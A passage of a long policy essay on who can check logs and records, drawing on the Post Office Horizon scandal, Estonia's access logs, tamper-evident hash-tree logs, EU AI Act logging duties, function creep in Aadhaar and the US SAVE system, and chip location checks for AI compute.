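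A cloud bill resembles a payment record. The customer objects if the provider charges for computing hours it didn't supply, and the provider loses money if it records too few. But billing gives neither of them a reason to record whether the customer trained a chatbot or a model that designs viruses.

The electricity record is more promising, because a power company normally gains nothing by helping a data centre hide its consumption. An inspector could compare the power company's meter readings with the computing that the data centre's owner reports. This check would fail if the data centre generated its own power, and it would be weak against a government that controlled the power company.

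A large developer that trains models in its own data centre has no customer for the training run and no supplier who sees what the chips are doing. Its employees may know, but they don't lose money if the log is wrong. The same applies when the developer uses a new model internally before release. The runs that most concern regulators can therefore leave records that only the developer has a reason to check.

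In some cases, regulators could give someone besides the seller a reason to correct register entries. For example, a licensing service could refuse to license a chip until its seller had reported the sale to that buyer. A legitimate buyer would then insist on a correct entry, because it couldn't use the chip without one. The rule wouldn't reveal what the buyer later did with the chip, and smugglers would look for chips that needed no licence, but millions of entries would gain this second check.

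## Logs and whether outsiders can trust them

A developer that trains models on its own chips may be the only party with a reason to check its logs. The British Post Office was in a similar position with Horizon, the accounting system its branches began using in 1999. Horizon kept a detailed record of every branch's transactions, and prosecutors relied on those records to convict people of stealing money that, in many cases, had never been missing. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts reported convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900.

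### How Horizon produced shortfalls

Most post offices are small shops run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out.

The subpostmaster then counted the money. If there was less than Horizon's records showed, the difference was a shortfall, and the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay it. But the shortfall alone couldn't show whether a thief had taken the money, a clerk had mistyped an amount, or Horizon had recorded a transaction wrongly.

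In October 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, sent £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. When she recorded its arrival, the screen didn't clear, so she pressed Enter several times. Horizon, the system Fujitsu built and ran, recorded four deliveries totalling £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found 112 similar cases over the previous five years.

About 550 people, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office, and the High Court (2019) found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the bugs and the years in which branches experienced them.

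Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a figure. To start a new accounting period, they had to declare that the books balanced and either pay the shortfall or agree to settle it later. Some signed accounts they knew to be wrong because they couldn't pay and wanted to keep their shops open. Prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. Their signatures, like those of the ration-shop customers in Jharkhand who signed for grain they hadn't received, show only that signing was the best choice available to them.

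### Who could change a branch's accounts

The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) describes how Fujitsu built Horizon. In the older version, computers in each branch stored that branch's transactions and copied them to a data centre. Horizon Online, which replaced it in 2010, stored transactions in a central database.

In the older version of Horizon, Fujitsu's support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and the entries could look as if somebody had made them at the counter. In Horizon Online, a few staff with privileged access could change the central database directly. Until July 2015, logs of that access recorded when these users signed on and off but not what they did in between. In 2015 the Post Office was still publicly denying that anybody could alter branch records remotely.

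Fujitsu's staff needed some access of this kind to repair faults, and the court did not find that they had used it to steal. But because they had it, an entry under a subpostmaster's name did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it.

Horizon could also record its own actions as a user's. In 2012 the branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire, lost its connection during a customer's bill payment, and Horizon automatically reversed the transaction. The records that the Post Office normally consulted showed the reversal under the subpostmaster's user name. He denied making it, and only more detailed data from Fujitsu confirmed that he was right. The Post Office analyst who examined the case warned in 2013 that colleagues might misread the same kind of data when giving evidence in prosecutions.

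### Who held the audit data

Fujitsu kept a fuller set of records in a separate audit store that subpostmasters could not search. They could view reports on their own branch's screen, but these covered a limited period and didn't show faults elsewhere in the system. The Post Office could request extracts from Fujitsu, but under its contract it had to pay extra after 720 requests a year. This gave it a financial reason to limit requests, and it often relied on summary data instead.

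A defendant had to get the extracts through the Post Office, which in many cases was also the prosecutor. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that had put about 60 branches' accounts out of balance. They noted that it could affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data, but nobody told the defence about the bug. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew.

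The 550 claimants who sued the Post Office struggled to get the records, even with experienced lawyers. Fujitsu kept a list of known errors for its support staff, which the Post Office at first resisted handing over. The Post Office disclosed about 5,000 further entries, mostly earlier versions, only after the trial had finished hearing evidence. Fujitsu also had standard wording for witness statements that vouched for its data, and the judge found that an employee had tried to mislead him by denying that this wording existed. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party should present a realistic case with carefully considered evidence.

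Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's final report in July 2025. It deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

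### The presumption that computers work correctly

A change in English law made it easier to convict people on these records. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It considered the test impractical for increasingly complex systems and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong input. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, as Horizon was reaching branches across the country.

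Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence a defendant would need is usually unavailable to anyone without access to the system.

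Lee Castleton's case shows how this can go wrong even without a criminal charge. He reported unexplained shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington and called the Post Office's helpline dozens of times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the court held that the losses were real, largely because he had signed the accounts and couldn't identify a fault in Horizon. He had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

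The presumption also fails to separate whether a system works as its designers intended from whether it is right about a particular person. If diverted chips are rare, for example, most of the chips a location check flags may be legitimate even when every server is working properly. A regulator who relied on such a flag in court should have to give the check's error rate as well as evidence that the check was working.

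#### The state of reform

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. The ministry suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, such as accounting systems, automated fraud detection and AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

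In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a web version of the parliamentary record. In March she proposed a more flexible amendment, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that she withdrew this amendment too, because the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to deal with the problem through court rules.

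The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which is responsible for those rules, has moved cautiously. Its *Minutes* (2026) for 1 May show that it approved a draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Members worried that every case involving computer output would require proof that the computer worked correctly. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly came into force on 5 October. It does not change the part on hearsay, where the draft would most naturally belong, and the presumption remains the law in England and Wales.

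The committee's concern about cost is reasonable, because courts handle many routine cases, such as speeding, in which nobody doubts the computer. Other countries are stricter, however. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since 2009, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating such evidence. He noted that their criminal courts still function. This suggests that a stricter rule is workable, but it doesn't show how many faulty records such a rule catches.

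A better compromise would require disclosure once a defendant disputes a record. In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall and Martyn Thomas, proposed that the party relying on a system should first hand over its list of known errors and evidence of how it manages changes and security. That party would have to prove more only if those documents raised doubts. Most speeding cases would be unaffected. The change would also help answer Baroness Kidron's question in the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, about how someone is supposed to contest an error without proper access to the system that made it.

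Old records may not exist when someone asks for them. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the same debate that when he first raised Capture's faults, the Post Office said it had no information about the program. Campaigners had to piece the details together. In March 2026, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

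### Estonia's access logs

Estonians can see the kind of records about themselves that British subpostmasters could not. When one agency sends another a signed request through X-Road, both keep a copy and a separate service time-stamps it. If the police ask the population register for a person's address, the register can later prove that the police sent the request, and the police cannot plausibly dispute the date. To hide the request, someone would have to remove it from both logs.

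This arrangement proves which organisation made a request, but not that it had a good reason. Since 2017, people have therefore been able to check for themselves through the Data Tracker, a service on the state's web portal. Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* reports that anyone can log in and see who accessed their data in government registers and when. A patient is much better placed than an auditor to notice that a clinic she has never visited opened her file.

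Some important activity never appears in the tracker. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that each database's owner has to build its own connection to the service, so queries to unconnected databases don't appear. The law also lets agencies hide some queries, for example during a criminal investigation. No log of queries can show what an official did with the information after reading it.

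The tracker has exposed misuse on a large scale. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that people found queries they couldn't explain, such as doctors opening their records when they hadn't had an appointment for some time. The cause was often software that automatically requested data without a legal basis. Many institutions' systems sent a broad query when a narrower one would have been enough. An individual who passed on data this way could be fined €1,200, and a company €32,000.

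These queries were in the agencies' own logs, correctly signed and time-stamped, but the problem became clear only when the people affected could read them. That is a strong argument for giving affected people access, though such access has limits. e-Estonia reports that X-Road carried almost 986 million requests in 2018, about 750 per resident. Many didn't concern individuals, but few people would read even a fraction of the rest, and most couldn't judge whether an unfamiliar query was legitimate.

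The consequences for misuse can also be small. In 2020 the data protection authority fined a police officer €48 for searching a police database for private purposes, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*. A more serious case was the scandal over officials who looked into people's bank accounts without authorisation. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the justice ministry planned an audit of the requests and that three parliamentary committees arranged a joint meeting. Such an audit needs a complete record of the requests, but a record alone didn't stop officials from making them.

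### How a tamper-evident log works

Estonia's logs are hard to alter because two organisations hold them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, offers similar protection even though only one organisation runs each log. Google engineers developed it after the break-in at DigiNotar, in which an intruder issued certificates that the company's records didn't show. A certificate authority now submits each certificate to several logs run by different organisations, and anyone can download the entries.

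#### Hash trees

The log computes a hash of each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, called the root, is left. With eight entries, the log calculates

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), and so on,

then h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈), and finally

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈).

Changing one character of an entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. The log's operator signs and publishes the root at regular intervals. Once outsiders have a copy of the root, the operator can't rewrite an earlier entry without producing a root that doesn't match theirs.

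The operator can prove that entry 3 is in the log by supplying h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, without showing the other seven entries. A checker hashes entry 3 herself, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the final hash matches the published root, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂(n) hashes for n entries. That is three hashes for eight entries and 30 for a billion, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, less than a page of plain text.

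A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. X-Road also uses hash trees, so that one time stamp can cover a batch of messages.

#### Why somebody has to watch

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different root to each of two groups. Each version would pass every test on its own. People would discover the deception only by comparing roots between the groups, so outsiders have to collect roots from different places and check that they match.

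Outsiders also have to read the entries. In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec said its staff had made 23 test certificates. After Google and others found more in the logs, Symantec identified another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec's first count had been more than a hundred times too low, and outsiders could show this because they had the records.

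Ten years later, nobody was watching the logs closely enough to catch unauthorized certificates quickly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates, without Cloudflare's permission, for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet service that Cloudflare runs. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after somebody mentioned them on a mailing list. Cloudflare runs one of these logs and offers customers a service that monitors them, but it admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

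#### False and missing entries

Once a log publishes a root that covers an entry, the hash tree protects that entry from undetected changes, but it doesn't ensure that the entry is true. Symantec's unauthorised certificates, for example, were genuine log entries with valid proofs.

A tamper-evident log would have helped the subpostmasters in some ways. If each branch had received a root every evening, Fujitsu could not have altered earlier days' transactions unnoticed. If each entry had also needed a signature from a key held in the branch, a transaction inserted from Fujitsu's offices would have been recognisable. But the log would have preserved the four deliveries recorded at Dalmellington just as it would a correct entry, and a prosecutor might even have told the jury that the figures were mathematically proven.

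The tree also cannot show that nothing was left out, because a certificate that its issuer never submitted leaves no trace in it. Browsers solve most of this problem from outside the log. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it within 24 hours, and Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises since 2018. An attacker can still issue a secret certificate, but Chrome users will see a warning instead of the website. The system works because hundreds of millions of browsers reject unlogged certificates, and the browser makers have no reason to help a cheating certificate authority.

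### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties to keep AI logs. They cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits. They fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
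|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

Article 12 defines the events to be logged by their purpose. They must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

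Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

National authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request under Article 21, and deployers have a general duty to cooperate with those authorities. The Act gives no such right to the person whose application the system rejected. She can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain significant decisions, and she may be able to get her personal data under data protection law, but neither is the same as access to the log.

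The 2026 amendment postponed these duties, along with the other main high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and welfare. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exemption for older systems also covers logging.

### Testing the AI Act against Horizon and Estonia

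Suppose an employer screens job applications with a high-risk system that the provider hosts on its own servers, much as Fujitsu hosted Horizon. The system scores a woman's application at 31 out of 100 and rejects it. Nine months later, she learns that many women with similar careers also got low scores, and she complains.

By then the employer may have deleted the logs. It could argue that it complied with the six-month minimum, although she could reply that a recruitment system's purpose calls for a longer period. Many of the subpostmasters needed records more than ten years old. A regulator should at least require companies to keep logs until after the time limit for bringing a claim has passed, and to stop deleting them as soon as somebody complains.

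If the logs still exist, it may be unclear who has them. Both articles cover only logs that a company itself controls, and the employer may see only the final score. The Post Office similarly depended on Fujitsu, and subpostmasters depended on both. An employer could protect itself with a contract that requires the provider to hand over full logs within a few days, without a charge for each request.

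The log could also record too little. The date, the applicant's number and the score would show that a decision took place, but an investigator would also need the application as the system received it, the exact version of the model, and any settings or instructions that applied. If the provider had since updated the model, running the application again could produce a different score. A digest of the model's weights in each entry would at least show which version to test. Article 12's reference to substantial modifications suggests a need for this kind of record, but the article doesn't prescribe a format.

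Even a complete log would mostly show what the system did, not why. Many systems generate written reasons, and a log can preserve them accurately, but a language model's stated reasons don't always match what determined its output. An investigator would learn more by changing one detail of an application, such as the applicant's sex, running it again and comparing the scores.

The three articles don't require a tamper-evident log, a copy outside the company or a record of what administrators did. The Act does require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs, but the provider itself could still change a log before handing it over, and the authority might have no way to tell. The same gap existed in Horizon, where Fujitsu's privileged users could change a database that prosecutors treated as reliable.

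EU law handles the burden of proof better than English law. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the job applicant could not use it for a lost opportunity. In the cases it covers, a company that withholds its logs weakens its own position, instead of benefiting as the Post Office did for years by withholding what it knew.

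### What a better AI log would look like

The job applicant's rejection could come with a signed receipt containing the hash of her log entry. The provider would send the log's root hash to the regulator every hour. If she later complained, the provider would have to produce an entry that matched her receipt and a proof that the entry was under the published root. If the entry was missing, her receipt would prove it. A union or consumer group could offer a tool that did the check, so she wouldn't have to understand the mathematics.

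A million decisions a year would produce only 32 megabytes of hashes, and each proof would need only 20 of them. The entries could stay private, since the regulator would receive only the root hashes. The provider should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody who knew most of a short entry could guess the rest by trying every possible score.

Receipts would help only with decisions about people who know a decision was made. In an internal training run, the developer has nobody to give a receipt to. The developer could send hourly roots to inspectors, which would stop it from rewriting its account of last month's training after an accident or a leak. It could still write a false account from the start, or leave out a whole cluster. To detect that, inspectors would have to compare the log with something the developer doesn't control, such as a power company's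 meter readings.

An agreement could also copy the browsers' rule and make unlogged work useless or impossible. For example, a cloud company could refuse to host a model without a logged training history, or chips could be designed not to start a large job until an outside log had signed for it. A developer with its own data centres could easily avoid the first rule. The second would be harder to avoid but would bring back the danger of an outage that stops every chip.

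Somebody also has to be paid to read the logs if nobody has a reason of their own to do it. Google had its own domains to protect when it caught Symantec, and Estonians are curious about who has looked at their files. A regulator with a few dozen staff and a billion AI log entries has neither motive and couldn't read every entry by hand. It could write software to search for the most important patterns, such as gaps in time, sudden changes of model version or entries that administrators made by hand. Outside researchers with access to the same entries would probably find patterns the regulator hadn't thought to search for.

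If an AI company faces a penalty because of entries in an oversight log, it should get what Misra's lawyers asked for: the full entries, the list of known faults and the record of everyone who could have changed the entries. Some of this would help someone cheat, so a court might restrict it to the company's lawyers and experts. A small cloud customer that loses its computing time because of someone else's faulty chip should get the same access. Such a customer is far more likely than a large developer to be in Castleton's position.

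## Function creep and technical limits on it

A log detailed enough to clear a wrongly accused company is also useful for other purposes. A tax office could use it to estimate the company's income, and an intelligence agency could see which customers rent the most computing. Such uses can arise even if nobody planned them when the log was set up. India built Aadhaar to deliver welfare, but banks, phone companies and the tax office now rely on it too. US officials screen voter rolls with a database built to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits.

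### How a system acquires new uses

Most of the cost of an identity system is enrolling people. Once nearly everybody has a number, another organisation can start checking those numbers for little more than the price of a scanner and a connection.

Organisations then add the number to their own databases, which makes the databases easier to join. Suppose a government has 50 databases with no common identifier. To combine any two, officials have to match names and birth dates, and there are 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). If they add the same ID number to every database, they need only 50 rounds of matching, and afterwards anyone with access to two databases can join them almost instantly.

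The law may not slow function creep much. Legislatures often let ministers decide who may use a system, and ministers can add users by issuing a rule, without a new vote.

### Aadhaar's expansion

India's government set up the Aadhaar identity authority by executive order in 2009, and Parliament passed no law on Aadhaar until 2016. The law's full title refers to the "targeted delivery" of subsidies, benefits and services, but section 57 also let companies and individuals use the Aadhaar number to establish a person's identity under any law or contract.

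| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Use limited to subsidised food and cooking fuel during a legal challenge, with four more schemes added in October | Supreme Court |
| March 2016 | Aadhaar Act, including section 57 | Parliament |
| March 2017 | Number required for tax returns from July | Parliament |
| March 2017 | Phone companies told to recheck all customers through Aadhaar | Telecoms department |
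| June 2017 | Number required for bank accounts | Finance ministry |
| September 2018 | Welfare and tax uses upheld, compulsory bank and phone uses struck down | Supreme Court |
| March–July 2019 | Voluntary use by banks and phone companies allowed | Government, then Parliament |
| August 2020 | Government bodies allowed to use Aadhaar for "good governance" | IT ministry |
| January 2025 | Private bodies allowed to apply under the same rules | IT ministry |

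Four of the five judges upheld most of the Act in 2018. They accepted that the state could require Aadhaar for welfare and tax, but struck down the part of section 57 that let private bodies demand it under a contract. They considered the bank rule disproportionate because it treated every account holder as a possible money launderer. No law authorised the phone rule. The judges also cut how long the authority could keep authentication records, from five years to six months. The fifth judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act. He called it "a fraud on the Constitution" that the government had passed the Act as a money bill, which the upper house can't block.

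About five months after the judgment, the government issued an ordinance that let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again, and Parliament made it law in July. Critics saw this as a way around the court. The government could answer that it had fixed the defects the judges identified, since the new law made this use voluntary and let customers offer another document, such as a passport. The text of the law supports that answer, but customers have little choice in practice if they are told that verification takes two minutes with Aadhaar and a week with a passport.

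The 2025 rules went further by letting private bodies apply to use Aadhaar authentication for purposes such as "ease of living", a phrase that could cover almost any service. Parliament did not vote on the rules beforehand. The relevant ministry and the identity authority review each application, and the IT ministry decides.

*Public Infrastructure and Private Surveillance in India's Aadhaar System* (Huynh, 2025) reports that HyperVerge, a company that matches faces with Aadhaar records, states in its privacy policy that it may use people's personal information to train its models. HyperVerge relies on clients such as banks to get consent, so someone who opens a bank account may supply training data to a company she has never heard of. Huynh also cautions against exaggerating the problem, since officials vet the private applicants and the identity expert Ritul Gaur told him that government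 bodies still carry out more than half of all authentications.

### From benefits to voter rolls

The US Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system changed much faster. It dates from 1987 and originally helped agencies check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Election officials could use it before 2025 but rarely did, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). They had to pay for each query, enter one person at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had. SAVE also returned no information on US-born citizens.

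In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data. The department dropped SAVE's fees, allowed bulk uploads, connected the system to Social Security records and let officials search by Social Security number. A senior official said his team had tested and released the new version in two weeks, according to The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. By October, states had submitted more than 46 million voter queries. The department published its formal notice of the changes, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, only at the end of that month.

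#### How many citizens SAVE wrongly flagged

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of the new SAVE in December 2026. *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and that 22% of those people were citizens. The center thinks the true share is probably higher. The study's detailed data came from only four jurisdictions, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026).

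If both rates held everywhere, SAVE would flag 180 of every million voters, and about 40 of the 180 would be citizens. A defender could accurately say that SAVE wrongly flags about 0.004% of voters, and a critic that about 22% of its flags are wrong. The critic's figure matters more to an official deciding what to do about a flag.

Texas announced in October 2025 that SAVE had flagged 2,724 voters, and in September 2026 it confirmed that at least 578 of them were citizens, a similar share at 21%, according to *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026). An earlier survey of 97 Texas counties by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica had found that just over 5% of flagged voters had proved their citizenship, so the measured error rate rose about fourfold as officials checked more people. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*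 (Contreras, 2026) reports that the state also referred 117 people for investigation.

In Denton County, officials established the citizenship status of only 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve of the 26 (46%) were citizens, which is 14% of everyone flagged. As the state had instructed, the county's elections administrator removed people who didn't provide proof by the deadline, but he feared some of them were eligible.

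The Washington Times (2026) reports that the immigration service told Congress SAVE was 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% the year before. That rate covers only the manual checks that staff make after the software flags somebody.

#### Why reuse made the errors worse

SAVE now had the same weakness as E-Verify, because Social Security files often still list naturalised citizens as foreigners. The immigration service has better records of who has naturalised, but staff could not reliably search them without the immigration number. SAVE had worked for benefits agencies partly because they can ask applicants for that number. Election offices usually can't supply it, so SAVE fell back on the Social Security files.

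SAVE was built to check benefits applicants, who are expecting a decision and can bring more documents if the check fails, but a voter may not know that anyone is checking. Missouri told county clerks to bar flagged voters temporarily before anybody had confirmed the results, which is a fail-closed setting. After corrections, the list of flagged voters in St. Louis County fell from 691 people to 133. Brian Broderick, who leads the immigration service's verification division, said that states decide how to use the results. But he also said that SAVE refers flagged voters to his department for possible criminal investigation, which is a further use of the system.

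In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expansion for breaching privacy law and other statutes. By then, states had made about 60 million voter queries, by the government's count. On 25 September the Supreme Court let the expanded system resume. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the harm of wrongly burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government.

### The case for reuse

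New uses of a digital ID system can save people time and money. A 2023 World Bank document for the G20 put the cost of signing up an Indian bank customer at $23 without shared digital systems and $0.10 with them. The figures depend on what they include, but a bank that can check a fingerprint has less paper to handle. If each agency built its own identity system instead, people would have to enrol many times, and those with worn fingerprints or missing papers could fail each time.

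SAVE has a similar defence. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) argues that accurate data could remove the need to demand physical proof of citizenship, a demand that would burden every voter instead of a few. Utah checked more than 2 million voter records in 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones, which is useful evidence for anyone worried about illegal voting. Richer's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal* (2026) predicts little effect on how elections run and perhaps a small improvement in voter rolls.

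Legislatures have also approved some of the new uses. India's Parliament voted for the tax requirement and for voluntary use by banks and phone companies. These uses are not function creep in the strict sense, since they were authorised. People who gave their fingerprints to get subsidised grain might still object, because they can't take the fingerprints back.

Friedman, who led the think tank's study, considers SAVE good at confirming that people are citizens and poor at establishing that they aren't. This suggests accepting its confirmations of citizenship and treating a flag only as a reason to investigate further. The Bipartisan Policy Center also warns that election offices can't rely on SAVE long term without explicit legal authority. Relying on executive permission is risky both for the organisations that use a system and for the people whose records it holds, because the next administration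 or a court can withdraw that permission.

### Identifiers that are hard to join

Austria tries to limit function creep through the design of its identifiers. Under its E-Government Act of 2004, the tax office and a health agency hold different identifiers for the same person, and neither can work out the other's.

The calculation starts with a person's 12-digit number in the central register of residents. A government authority encrypts that number with a secret key to produce a base number, which ordinary agencies may not store. It then computes

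sector identifier = H(base number ‖ sector code),

where H is a one-way hash function and the code stands for a field such as tax or health. The tax office always gets the same identifier for the same person, so it can still find duplicates. But it can't reverse the hash to recover the base number, which it would need to calculate the health identifier.

The encryption step is essential. If the authority hashed the 12-digit number directly, an agency could try all trillion possibilities in less than two minutes with one graphics card computing ten billion hashes a second.

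When the tax office has a legal reason to exchange data with another agency, it can ask the authority for the person's identifier at that agency. The authority encrypts the identifier so that only the other agency can read it. Officials at the two agencies therefore can't merge their files by identifier without the authority, which can refuse the request or keep a record of it.

Agencies could still try to match records by name and birth date. Austria has about 9 million people, most of them born on one of roughly 30,000 dates, so about 300 people share each date, and a full name would usually single out one of them. Such matching makes mistakes when names change or clerks misspell them, but it would be good enough for many purposes. Sector identifiers therefore work best if agencies also store as few personal details as possible. They also depend on a root of trust, because anyone with the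 authority's secret key could calculate every identifier in the country.

#### India's virtual IDs

India added a comparable protection in 2018, eight years after it issued the first Aadhaar number. A holder can generate a virtual ID, a random 16-digit number to use instead of the Aadhaar number, and can replace it at any time. The identity authority also began giving some organisations a token in place of the Aadhaar number. Each of these organisations gets a different token for the same person, much as in Austria.

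Few people seem to use virtual IDs. *State of Aadhaar*, a 2019 survey by the consultancy Dalberg, found that most residents had never used any of the newer features, including virtual IDs, though the survey is old and doesn't isolate virtual IDs. Low uptake is easy to explain, because holders have to generate a virtual ID themselves, while their real number is already printed on a card. In Austria, people get separate identifiers automatically.

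The tokens need no effort from holders, but they have gaps too. Organisations legally required to use Aadhaar numbers could keep storing them, and these included some with the most revealing records, such as the tax office. Many other databases already contained the numbers by 2018, and issuing tokens doesn't remove them.

#### Legal and technical limits compared

India's Supreme Court could weigh the purposes for which Aadhaar was used, which no hash function can do. It allowed Aadhaar for tax but refused to make it compulsory for phones. However, the ruling came more than a year after phone companies had started rechecking customers, and the government partly reversed it within months. US judges also intervened only after states had checked tens of millions of voters using SAVE.

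Austria's identifiers protect people without anyone having to complain, and they restrain even officials who would break a rule if they thought nobody would notice. A new law could still order the authority to join every file, but passing such a law or giving such an order is harder to do quietly than running a database query. For the same reason, the protection has to be in place from the start, while the files are still separate.

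### From locating a chip to switching it off

A chip that answers location checks already has a signing key, a connection to a trusted server and an owner with a duty to respond, all of which could serve other purposes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that the network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The servers would therefore cost at most $12.5 million a year, and adding a second kind of check on the same chips would increase that very little. Some checks, however, would need much more than a small code change.

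| Step | What the operator could do | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Rule out that a chip is in a distant country | A software update on recent chips, and trusted servers |
| Activity monitoring | See roughly when chips are busy | Software, using power and temperature readings that owners already collect |
| Workload verification | Establish which model a chip trained, and on what data | Unsolved research, and probably new hardware beside the chip |
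| Disabling with the owner's cooperation | Stop a chip through an update or licence | Software the owner agrees to install |
| Disabling against the owner's will | Stop a chip whose owner tries to prevent it | New hardware that resists tampering |

The easiest way to expand a chip-location system would be to monitor the chips' activity too. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, points out that location software can run separately from a chip's work and reveal nothing about it. It adds that power readings, which chip operators already collect, could reveal when somebody is training a model. The group makes this comparison to show that location data is relatively harmless, but a regulator could just as easily ask for the power readings next.

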